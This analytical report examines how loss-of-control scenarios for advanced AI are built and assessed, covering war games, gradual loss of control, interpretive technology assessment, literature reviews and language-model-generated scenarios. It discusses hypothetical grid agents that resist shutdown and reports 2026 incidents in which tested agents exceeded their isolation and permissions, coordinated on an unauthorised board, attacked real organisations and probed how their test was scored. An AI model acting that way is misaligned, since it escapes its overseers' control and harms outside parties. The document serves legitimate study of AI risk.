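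No team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games often went better when players paused development earlier. A pause was apparently possible while nobody was about to win, but no longer by the last turn. If real governments and companies behave like the players, an agreement to pause has to come early.

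Real decision-makers may not behave like the players. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then analysed their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They built a race into the rules and deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly realistic. Most participants came from groups already interested in AI, mainly in Europe and North America. Players in the last half-hour of a game may also be curious to see the result of a dice roll, while a real company director has more to lose. The patterns in these games are therefore better evidence of how a race can unfold than of how often one would.

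Intelligence Rising ends the game when there is no longer a human decision-maker. Nobody plays the AI, and dice rolls determine what it turns out to be like. As in the *Loss of control* ending of Take-off, disaster can depend on something that nobody in the story could check.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario that begins after the crisis has started. Participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. This lets officials practise for a crisis, but only for one in which a government can still respond.

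### When control goes gradually

In all these examples, something dramatic eventually happens. People could also lose control through many small decisions, each made for a good reason, as in the passive loss of control on the invented grid. Decisions made outside the control room could add to the country's dependence, for example if a neighbouring country adopted the same agents so that the two grids could share reserves. A reviewer could approve each decision without noticing their combined effect.

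Research on electricity grids suggests that harm can come from the spread of AI as well as from any one system. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a grid on which more and more participants rely on AI. In the model, the grid could become less efficient if enough participants used AI, nothing limited what they could do, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. The result concerns efficiency rather than control, but it shows why an assessor can't judge the agents' effects by looking at one buyer at a time.

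*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites earlier work that separates "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a category similar to the second, called "hot mess", in which many factors combine to produce a very bad outcome and no single event is to blame. Its author guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will happen this way. If that guess is right, scenario writers who look for a turning point will tend to describe the less likely disasters.

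Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost it. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state. But in their model, loss of control still requires a trigger, either AI with the wrong goals or a malfunction. The gradual version of the grid story may have no such trigger, since the agents could work perfectly throughout.

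Their selection of scenarios also underrepresents gradual loss of control. They left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain. Two of the four scenarios they priced as extinction come from writers who were mainly concerned with disempowerment and named extinction as one form it could take, or the likeliest. They could put a price on extinction but not on powerlessness, so they kept only the extinction. The email story is gradual, since people take years to notice that they trust each other less, but the estimate reduces this to medical costs in one country.

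Gradual loss is hard to represent in a fault tree because the tree needs a top event that either happens or doesn't. The retirement of one more engineer is not such an event. An assessor can define one by setting a threshold, such as the point at which no crew can take over within a week, and then trace its causes. The tree still can't show the feedback between the loss of engineers and reliance on the agents because, like the futures wheel, it has no branch that leads back to its own cause.

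Role-play is more promising because players make their decisions one at a time and have to give reasons for them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that most participants showed little awareness that early policies would limit later ones, which is how humans would gradually lose control. Their own game is too coarse to show this process. It has four powerful teams and ends with a deployment, so it leaves out people in smaller roles, such as an engineer who leaves and isn't replaced.

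Players in a game about the invented grid could take the roles of the operator, the finance ministry, the steelworks and the engineers' union. After each three-year turn, the facilitator would work out how long the country would take to get the grid running without the agents. Half the groups would see this number every turn, and the others only at the end. If the groups that saw it every turn kept it low and the others let it grow to months, Parliament would have some evidence that publishing such a figure helps.

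Including the recovery time would also improve a written scenario. The author could give it at each date, from half an hour in the first year to several months in the fifteenth, and mark the decisions that lengthened it. The reader would then not need to know the exact day the country lost control. However, recovery time measures only practical dependence. Even if a country kept an excellent crew, the public might never accept the crew's decisions over the agents'.

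### Could anyone want it?

Scenario writers usually class loss of control as undesirable without discussion. Stix and colleagues define loss-of-control scenarios to include only negative outcomes. That is reasonable in a guide to preventing harm, but it means their study can't show whether losing control is always bad.

Barrett and Baum's model starts from the opposite assumption, that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is not a catastrophe until it does something catastrophic. They say that this assumption is contestable and that they don't advocate it. They point out that a reader can replace the condition "the AI's actions are unsafe" with "the AI's actions are safe" and keep much of the rest of the tree. The tree then describes a future in which people still lose control but may live very well.

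Intelligence Rising complicates the question by including several governments, so it mattered greatly to the players who lost control to whom. Even when the leading team had worked hard on safety, the other side sometimes started a conflict because it feared living forever under an opponent's values. The leader might have considered that same future safe and fully under control. Over the years, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. They came to see agreements that protect both sides' autonomy as often necessary for a good ending.

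Someone could sincerely want a future without human control. A patient who depends on a ventilator may care far more about never losing electricity than about who could overrule the AI agents. A person whose government mistreats them might expect a well-designed machine to govern better. Calling such people mistaken would impose one view of the good life on them.

The difficulty with choosing to give up control to an AI is that people could not reverse the decision. If the AI would return control whenever people asked, they would have a clear path to regaining it, and the situation would not meet the usual definitions of loss of control. A true loss of control is good only if the AI's goals start out good and stay good in circumstances nobody foresaw, when no one can correct them. People can reasonably hope for that, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify relying on it. Later generations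 would also have to live with the choice, and some might value self-government more than the people who gave it up did.

An assessor can describe such a future fairly by reporting how well people live in it separately from whether they could still change the arrangement. In the grid illustration, citizens could compare one set of agents that never fails but that nobody can switch off, and another that fails for a few hours each winter but answers to a crew. Some patients would probably choose the first. Parliament should hear their reasons and ask whether they would make the same choice for people who will be patients fifty years later.

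## Testing the assumptions behind loss-of-control scenarios

In one version of the grid story, engineers try to withdraw the agents' permissions and the agents stop them. The writer of this scene has assumed that the operator connected the agents to the system that grants permissions, and that software trained to balance a grid would come to resist a shutdown. Readers who are wondering how the story ends may accept both assumptions without noticing them.

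Hermeneutic, or interpretive, technology assessment is a way to find such assumptions. The assessor studies the assumptions behind a vision of the future and how that vision affects people today, without judging whether it will come true.

### Visions of the future as evidence about the present

The approach gets its name from Armin Grunwald, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to *The Futures Circle* (Mehnert, 2024), Grunwald wanted to make debates about new technologies more transparent before anyone can know their consequences.

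In *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) argue that people build their visions of the future from what they know, want and fear today. Each vision favours some options over others and often makes the favoured ones look inevitable. An assessor who points this out can bring neglected options back into the debate, including "low-tech" or "no-tech" ones such as home insulation.

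Assessors also have to examine their own role, because the scenarios they write and the advice they give politicians help to shape the futures they study. Parliament's assessment office would therefore have to read its own blackout scenario as critically as the operator's promises.

Many visions of the future have what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls an "if and then" structure. If a technology can do a certain thing, then something follows that demands attention. The "if" is easy to forget. People may begin by saying that AI agents will seize the power grid if they become cleverer than human engineers, and soon be debating the seizure as though it were certain.

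### The Futures Circle

Grunwald's questions about a vision include where it comes from, what its hidden premises are and how people use it in public debate. Mehnert thinks these questions are overwhelming to answer all at once. He sorts them into three steps taken from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of how stories relate to life.

The first step, *prefiguration*, covers what the makers of a vision brought to it from their own culture. Mehnert cites Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's comparison of official attitudes to nuclear power. After accidents such as Three Mile Island, the American government saw itself as a responsible regulator containing a danger. The South Korean government saw nuclear power as a route to prosperity and growth. The assessor also looks for what the makers left out.

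In the second step, *configuration*, the assessor examines how the makers put the vision together. The medium matters because a writer can claim that everyone will be happy, while a film-maker has to show what happy people do all day. Genre matters too, because science fiction needs conflict and writers often create it by making technology the villain. Even the phrase "emerging technology" is a metaphor. It suggests a rising tide, which leads people to ask when the technology will arrive instead of whether it should.

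*Refiguration*, the third step, concerns how the vision affects its audience. Mehnert's example is Moore's law, the claim that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies treated this claim as a law of nature, though it isn't one. Each company assumed that its competitors would keep up the pace and was afraid to fall behind. The results of this step become part of the culture from which people draw their next vision, which is why Mehnert calls the framework a circle.

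Suppose the grid operator and a campaign group each release a short film about the invented agents.

| Step | The operator's film | The campaign group's film |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefiguration** | It assumes that people are slow and that automation is progress. | It assumes that intelligent machines want power. |
| **Configuration** | It shows a bright city and an empty control room, and leaves out the steelworks. | It follows one engineer through one terrible night, and leaves out ten years of staff cuts. |
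| **Refiguration** | Fewer students apply to train as grid engineers. | Parliament demands an off switch, but doesn't ask who would run the grid after someone used it. |

If few engineers remain ten years later, the operator can truthfully say in its next film that the country has no alternative to the agents.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) similarly analyses three real texts about AI. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction. Another is a manifesto for faster technological growth by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. The paper examines the society each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into scientific progress and how much people can still influence.

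They conclude that all three currents of thought present AI's path as predetermined, which narrows the policies people consider. Their own findings don't fully support this conclusion. DAIR treats refusing a harmful technology as a real option, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, which would make little sense if nobody could influence AI's path. They also examined only one text per group, which is a small sample.

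A more basic limit of interpretation is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If a battery manufacturer paid for the campaign group's film, viewers would have a reason to check its claims, but the blackout could still happen. Mehnert also doesn't prescribe a single method. An assessor might use discourse analysis, interviews or film studies, depending on the material, so two assessors could interpret the same vision differently.

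### What 81 papers took for granted

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety had published the warning earlier that year. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite this as an example of how visions of uncontrollable AI already influence politics. They wanted to know how well researchers justify such visions.

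On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched two databases of academic literature, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, and uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They chose these databases because they expected the indexed journals to scrutinise arguments strictly. The search found 233 records, 45 of them duplicates. After reading the abstracts of the other 188, they kept 110, then dropped 29 that turned out not to meet their criteria. At least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

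They examine how the papers define AI and connect it to existential risk, how the papers deal with time, probability and plausibility, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the papers discuss.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a competitor of humans. These papers measure progress by performance in games such as chess or on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and too readily infer general ability from success in one task. A considerable proportion of the papers connect loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history into the periods before and after AI becomes conscious of itself. At such points the papers tend to switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence, usually without defining it clearly.

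This criticism is fair when a paper makes consciousness a condition for loss of control, but loss of control doesn't require consciousness. An AI system could meet all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions (capabilities, propensity and opportunity) without being conscious.

The second finding concerns numerical forecasts, which Bareis and colleagues think pressure readers to act and make authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Several papers, including Cremer and Whittlestone's on canaries, cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within the next few years at 5 per cent. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues contrast such forecasts with the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that shortages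 of resources, the laws of physics and falling research productivity will hold AI back.

Readers are right to be suspicious of a number given without a derivation. But the percentages in the fault tree for the grid at least show how much depended on having a trained crew, which the word "plausible" would not have done.

The third finding is the most serious for scenario writers. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment, politics or ownership on which AI depends. In most of them, AI becomes more capable by itself. One of the few exceptions compares uncontrolled AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

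Bareis and colleagues use phrases such as "many papers" and seldom give counts, so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appears in 20 of the 81 papers or in 60. They have published the full list of papers, which lets others count. They also recognise that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, where critics seem to publish too. Some of the gaps have narrowed since their search. *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, both from 2025, deal at length with governments, companies and computing power.

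### The checklist

Bareis and colleagues used their findings to develop a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. The table below condenses its questions and applies them to the invented story in which the grid agents stop the engineers.

| What to examine | Questions from the checklist | The grid story |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison with humans** | Does the author use games and benchmarks as proof of progress? Which metaphors describe people and machines? | The agents forecast demand better than engineers do. That doesn't show that they could deceive anyone. |
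| **Speculative assumptions** | Does the definition of AI depend on consciousness or similar traits? What would prove that people had lost control? | The agents need no consciousness. The author should say how long recovery would take. |
| **Signs of development** | Does the author expect steady, exponential or uncertain growth? Does the author present the risk as something people can calculate? | Each percentage in the fault tree needs a reason. |
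| **Social and material setting** | Does the author discuss ownership, infrastructure and regulation? | Someone connected the agents to the permission system, and someone decided to employ fewer engineers. |
| **Who is speaking** | Do the authors or their organisations gain from drawing attention to AI? | The developer, the engineers' union and the battery manufacturer all have interests. |

The checklist is quick to use and requires no technical training. It has no scoring system, which is probably wise, because a scenario could do well on four rows and still depend on one absurd premise.

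However, its questions mainly test for exaggerated danger, and none tests whether an author has underestimated a risk. Parliament could correct this by applying the same questions to the operator's assurance that the agents will stay within their limits. That assurance may also rely on success in tests, and the operator has an obvious financial interest in it.

### Too many futures for scenarios?

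Citing Grunwald, Bareis and colleagues also write that argument can't reduce the futures of advanced AI "to a manageable number of assessable scenarios". In their view, assessors can therefore only ask how plausible these futures are, not forecast them or use scenarios to understand them. This claim, if correct, would undermine much of the work on scenarios of advanced AI.

Several teams have nevertheless produced manageable sets, such as GO-Science's five scenarios and the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings. But both teams relied heavily on judgement to reach them, which gives the claim some support.

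The claim is right if a set of scenarios has to represent every possible future. But Parliament only needs to know whether its plan would fail in some future it should take seriously, and finding one such future is useful even if thousands of others remain unexamined. Bareis and colleagues are less strict elsewhere in their review, where they prefer scenario building to calculated probabilities because scenarios leave room for interpretation.

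They conclude that existential risks from AI are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. The phrase comes from the historian David Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with our present ones. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they examined how 81 papers argue, not whether AI systems could escape control. A claim can be true even if the arguments for it are bad, so the risk itself still has to be investigated.

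### The Karlsruhe project

The review is the first stage of a project that was meant to include such an inspection. *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, describes the plan. The German research ministry funded ITAS's work on this question from 2024 to 2025. The team would base a Delphi survey on the literature study, then use expert interviews to evaluate the results of both and relate them to conditions in Germany. A sister project dealt with systemic risks, such as the effects of generative AI on society.

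The team also planned to commission outside opinions. In a call for proposals, ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, it offered up to €70,000 for a report on the technical conditions that the feared scenarios require and how far AI already meets them. The report was due on 30 September 2025, five months after the work was to begin. The contractors had to cover:

- which capabilities researchers consider dangerous, and which of them current AI systems have;
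- whether testing capabilities one at a time makes sense, given that they might be dangerous only in combination;
- which external conditions, such as access to resources, would turn these capabilities into a loss of control;
- the evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation and resources;
- which technical countermeasures might work.

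ITAS also told the contractors to separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture. Scenario writers could label their claims the same way, so that readers know which ones to question. In the grid story, the agents' permission to stop factories is verified knowledge because it is in the operator's plan. The claim that households would buy batteries after repeated power cuts is a well-founded assumption, and the claim that the agents would resist a shutdown is conjecture.

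In July 2026, ITAS's list of publications from the project included the review, several talks and a German article on AI out of control, but no results from the Delphi survey or the interviews. Those results would be valuable because the survey was meant to build on the review's questions about hidden assumptions. In the larger survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated risks rather than examining such assumptions.

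### Where is the resistance?

Bareis and colleagues found that most papers on uncontrollable AI leave out social conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control still treat society in too little depth, even though they are about the economy, culture and politics.

Jedlička concentrates on two accounts from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could replace people in work, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička welcomes their attention to society, but says that in these accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and people hardly respond to the decline. He considers this a form of technological determinism.

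Jedlička identifies several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička imagines a similar conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. Countries with different institutions would adopt AI at different speeds, so a loss of control need not happen everywhere. Some people might grow attached to AI companions, while others would rebel against systems that limited their freedom.

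Some of this is consistent with the gradual scenarios. Attachment to AI makes it harder to give up, and so does lock-in, another of Jedlička's mechanisms, in which early choices become difficult to reverse. He also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His examples show that people resist new technology, but they are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome.

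Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt. Jedlička reports that they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it, though he finds their treatment too brief. A defender of gradual scenarios could add that resistance loses its power as dependence on AI grows. If the engineers on the invented grid went on strike in the third year, the operator would still need them and would have to negotiate, but by the fifteenth year it might not notice a strike. Whether the public resists therefore matters less than whether it does so early enough, and a good scenario would give a date after which a strike would no longer work.

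Jedlička's main proposal is to separate two events that people usually combine. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as runaway self-improvement. A *social singularity* is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of this threshold, perhaps long before anyone reaches it. If enough people believed that AI was about to escape control, they might force governments to stop its development and so prevent the loss of control they expected. Assessors who later checked the scenario against events would have to ask whether it was wrong or had worked as a warning.

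Jedlička admits that he offers no procedure for turning these mechanisms into scenarios. Adding them all as drivers would be impractical, because five more yes-or-no drivers would turn the Centre for Future Generations' 210 combinations into 6,720. It would take less work to finish the scenarios as usual and then run each one again with organised resistance added at its most sensitive point.

### The incidents of 2026

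When Bareis and colleagues searched the databases in 2024, break-ins by AI agents at outside organisations without permission were still largely hypothetical. Then, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

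These incidents make it much more plausible that AI agents can exceed their permissions on real systems, and do so together, as many loss-of-control scenarios assume. A developer can also take a week to find out, as OpenAI did when it realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. The incidents did not require superintelligence, and they do not settle whether machines can be conscious.

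The incidents are weaker evidence for other premises. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. Researchers on instrumental convergence are interested in intermediate goals of this kind, but this one is very different from seeking power or survival. The agents were also taking a hacking test, and agents that schedule batteries might behave differently. The incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

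They also do not meet the usual definitions of loss of control, because people were able to regain control. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done. The grid story's most important assumption, that engineers try to stop the agents and fail, is still conjecture.

Both sides of the debate can find support in the details. Failed isolation and badly configured tests are the practical conditions that Bareis and colleagues want to draw attention to. OpenAI's reaction also fits Jedlička's argument. In August it said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, so people saw a danger and slowed down, which they seldom do in the gradual scenarios.

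OpenAI could pause then because the public didn't depend on the models it was training. If the grid agents exceeded their permissions in January, hospitals would be relying on them for power. Parliament could require the operator to run the grid without the agents for two weeks in winter before each loosening of their limits.

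## How well the methods work

A scenario is not wrong just because the future it describes never happens, but Parliament still wants to know whether the workshops on the grid were worth paying for.

Practitioners usually evaluate these methods by judging the scenarios they produce. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the common criteria: a scenario should be possible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge the organisation's expectations. A set of scenarios should also contain structurally different futures rather than variations on one story. But *Let's Talk Futures* notes that researchers in human–computer interaction seldom examine whether their far-future scenarios are plausible, and often skip the steps that would lead to them.

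A set of scenarios could meet all these criteria without changing how its readers think or act, so an assessor has to look at a method's effects to find out whether it works.

| Test | How the grid's assessors could apply it | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it find futures that others missed?** | Engineers list the dangers before a workshop, and outsiders count the sound additions afterwards. | People usually think of more on a second attempt, whatever the method. |
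| **Does it change participants' judgements?** | Participants answer the same questions before and after, and so do people who only read a briefing. | Judgements can change for the worse. |
| **Does it improve decisions?** | Two groups draft conditions for the agents, one with scenarios and one without. | It may take years to learn which conditions were better. |
| **Does it give similar results when repeated?** | Two teams run the same exercise with similar people. | Both teams may overlook the same thing. |

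### What computing researchers use scenarios for

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. It found 555 records from January 2015 to January 2025 and kept 59. Twenty-one of the 59 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

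The most common purpose was to learn what people need and value (22 papers). Others were to help marginalised groups imagine technologies for themselves (12), provoke ethical reflection (10), look for threats (10), and explore how people see a novel device or service (5). Testing whether scenarios work was not among the main purposes. Some of the researchers may have tested this along the way, but the review covers their aims and participants, not how well the methods worked.

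Participants rarely had much power. In 21 papers they only commented on or ranked material that others had prepared, in 13 they could change it, and in 17 they helped create it. In only five papers did they have authority over the whole process. In one of these, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they would want there. Three papers involved no participants. Projects that aimed to learn what people value tended to involve them least, which suits that aim poorly because people who can only rank finished scenarios cannot add one that is missing.

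The papers also made little use of scenarios for law and policy, where the reviewers see room for more. However, the reviewers left out journals of futures studies and social science, where researchers who test scenario methods may well publish.

### Finding futures that others missed

The best-known success comes from Shell. In the early 1970s, one of its planners' scenarios had producer states restricting the supply of oil, so Shell's leaders had already thought through that kind of disruption when the embargo came in 1973. This is encouraging, but the case is well known because the scenario turned out to be useful. Companies whose scenarios missed the embargo had little reason to publicise them, so Shell's example can't be used to estimate a success rate.

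Abdelwahed and his co-authors came closer to a test. They wrote rules for how relations between countries can change, gave a computer program the state of relations between six countries on 1 January 2021, and had it find every pattern of war and peace that could arise within five events. The program did not rank these by likelihood. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the 15 possible pairs went to war. Three wars broke out between these countries in the five years after that date, and each appeared at the end of a scenario.

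Someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But a person who had followed the news in 2021 wouldn't have picked at random, and the researchers published their rules in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. In a second case study, the program found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

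A better test would fix the rules now, then compare the program's results with events in 2031 and with what a few experts could write down in an afternoon without it. The self-assessment of *AI 2027* used predictions written in advance, but it measured their accuracy rather than whether the scenario contained anything other people had overlooked.

### Expert bias and changed minds

Scenario exercises are supposed to correct experts' biases. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites earlier work by Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, among others, on experts' tendency towards wishful thinking about what a technology will be able to do.

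Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have their own problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND, describes research suggesting that forecasters tend to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years regardless of when they are asked, although the data are limited. People who expect AI to succeed may also be more likely to work on it, and so to be included in surveys of experts.

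Expert forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap probably arises because experts answer differently when asked about jobs instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the second question requiring AI to be deployed across the economy, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

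It is less clear that scenarios correct such biases. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and two controlled studies from outside AI illustrate why. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that a scenario exercise made management students less influenced by how a problem was framed. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' confidence neither rose nor fell overall. They judged an investment more favorably if it did well in the scenario they had used and less favorably if it did badly, and after considering several scenarios they preferred more flexible investments.

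A preference for flexibility would be welcome on the invented grid, where Parliament wants to be able to reverse its decision. The other result is more awkward because, if people's judgements follow the scenario they read, members of Parliament who read about Ana's blackout will want telephone lines for care homes, and those who read about a windless week will want storage. Whoever selects the scenarios then has a great deal of influence over the decision, even without recommending anything. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, which would add to this influence. An assessor who reports that a workshop "changed minds" should therefore also report which scenarios the participants saw.

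### Language models as scenario writers

Writing scenarios takes time, so researchers have started using language models to do it. For *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett and colleagues used GPT-4 in February 2024 to write short stories about harm from AI in the news media, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires openness about the use of AI, and had it rewrite each story as if that law were in force.

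The researchers started with 50 kinds of harm that human scenario writers had identified earlier and asked GPT-4 for three pairs of stories about each, with an original and a rewritten story in every pair. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 kinds that GPT-4 could not portray adequately, which left 117 pairs. They recruited 234 people in the United States, each of whom rated three pairs from 1 to 5, so every pair had six raters. Half saw the original story first, and half saw the rewritten one first.

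| What people rated | Average for the original stories | Change when the law was in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity of the harm** | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| **Plausibility** | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| **Number of people affected** | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| **Concentration on vulnerable groups** | 3.06 | −0.13 |

People found the stories quite plausible and thought the law would help a little. Severity ratings fell most for copyright (0.89 points), personal autonomy (0.72) and work (0.63), and did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. The copyright figure comes from only three pairs of stories.

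One story about autonomy follows Mary, a reader whose political news is one-sided. In the rewritten version, a label tells her that AI wrote the articles, so she looks for opposing views by human authors. Raters scored this version two points less severe. But GPT-4 wrote the story so that Mary notices the label and acts on it, and raters could judge only her situation afterward. Real readers might ignore the label. The study compared just two versions of each story. A third version, rewritten around a law that could not reduce the harm, would be useful. If raters found that version less severe too, some of the improvement would come from the model's tendency to write laws that work.

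GPT-4's stories also covered a narrow range of harms. When the researchers asked only for harms to well-being, nine stories in ten were about mental harm and none was about physical harm. Even when they named each harm, GPT-4 failed to produce suitable stories about discrimination, physical harm or "machine autonomy". The last is a serious omission for anyone interested in loss of control. Newer models may cover these subjects without difficulty, but an assessor should still check a model's stories against a list drawn up by people. In this study, the researchers started with such a list and used GPT-4 only to write stories for it.

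Sarma and colleagues had several language models draft most of the RAND review. The human researchers found and corrected invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that the errors skewed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models could miss the same things.

### Language models as participants

A language model can also rate the stories in place of people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* adjusted a model's instructions until its scores resembled human ones, then compared its scores on 18 stories with those of 109 people. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility.

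Individual raters, however, agree little with each other. In an earlier set of 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, agreement between raters averaged only 0.07. If this figure is roughly the correlation between two people's ratings, the averages of two separate groups of six would correlate at only about 0.31. With 36 people in each group, about as many as rated each of the 18 stories, the correlation would be 0.73. Two panels of six using the invented grid could therefore rank the dangers quite differently, even if neither did anything wrong. An assessor who wants reproducible ratings needs dozens of raters, or a model that imitates the average of dozens.

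The model made it possible to search through billions of policy combinations, since the 31 candidate measures against political manipulation alone allow more than two billion. The recommendations depended heavily on how the researchers weighted harm, cost and public support. The best packages contained 11 measures on average when only the reduction in harm counted, but one or two when all three had equal weight. Repeated searches with the same weights often produced slightly different packages with similar scores. The model estimated how much less harm people would perceive, which may differ from how much harm a policy would prevent.

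A language model that imitates the average expert is the wrong tool for an assessor looking for unusual ideas. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares language models with human respondents to security surveys. The human experts often contradicted each other because they had worked in different places. The models gave moderate, general answers even when told to play distinct experts, and their answers hardly changed between survey years, although the humans' answers did.

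*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which is about predicting the success of business ventures, describes the use of models as a shift from idiosyncratic human error to systematic model error. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out when an assessor consults more people, but simulated participants that all come from the same model may repeat the same mistake, however many there are. Only one writer in a hundred wrote the story about two legal AI systems that covered up each other's errors, and a method that pulls every answer towards the middle would probably have lost it.

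### Forecasting a capability and forecasting its effects

The largest gap Sarma and colleagues identify concerns what people are trying to forecast. They separate three events that forecasters often confuse: an AI system first has some ability, organisations start using it regularly, and society measurably changes as a result. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

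The delays between these events vary widely. Productivity gains from electricity appeared in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. On the invented grid, agents might balance supply and demand perfectly in a laboratory, take over the real grid five years later, and make the last trained engineers redundant ten years after that. A forecast of the first date is almost no help in predicting the last, which is the date that matters for the passive form of loss of control.

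Most of the forecasting methods in the RAND review address when a technology will work, rather than when it will be adopted or change society. Scenario methods could help with these later stages, because they involve working out who would adopt a technology and how others would respond. They would add less if scenario writers assumed that society changes as soon as the technology works. In exercises held in 2024, participants proposed very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have. Two teams that get different results from the same scenario may therefore just have defined AGI differently.

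No one can yet check the long-range forecasts, because no forecast of AGI has been resolved in a way that would show who tends to be right. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, and planning for futures that are plausible, serious and neglected. This advice is sensible, but planners still face the same difficulty when they judge which futures are plausible.

### Use by governments

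Governments commission and read AI scenarios. GO-Science prepared an early version of its scenarios for the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and in May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*. Neither fact shows that a scenario changed a government's decision. Officials may quote a scenario that supports what they already wanted, or change their minds because of one without mentioning it.

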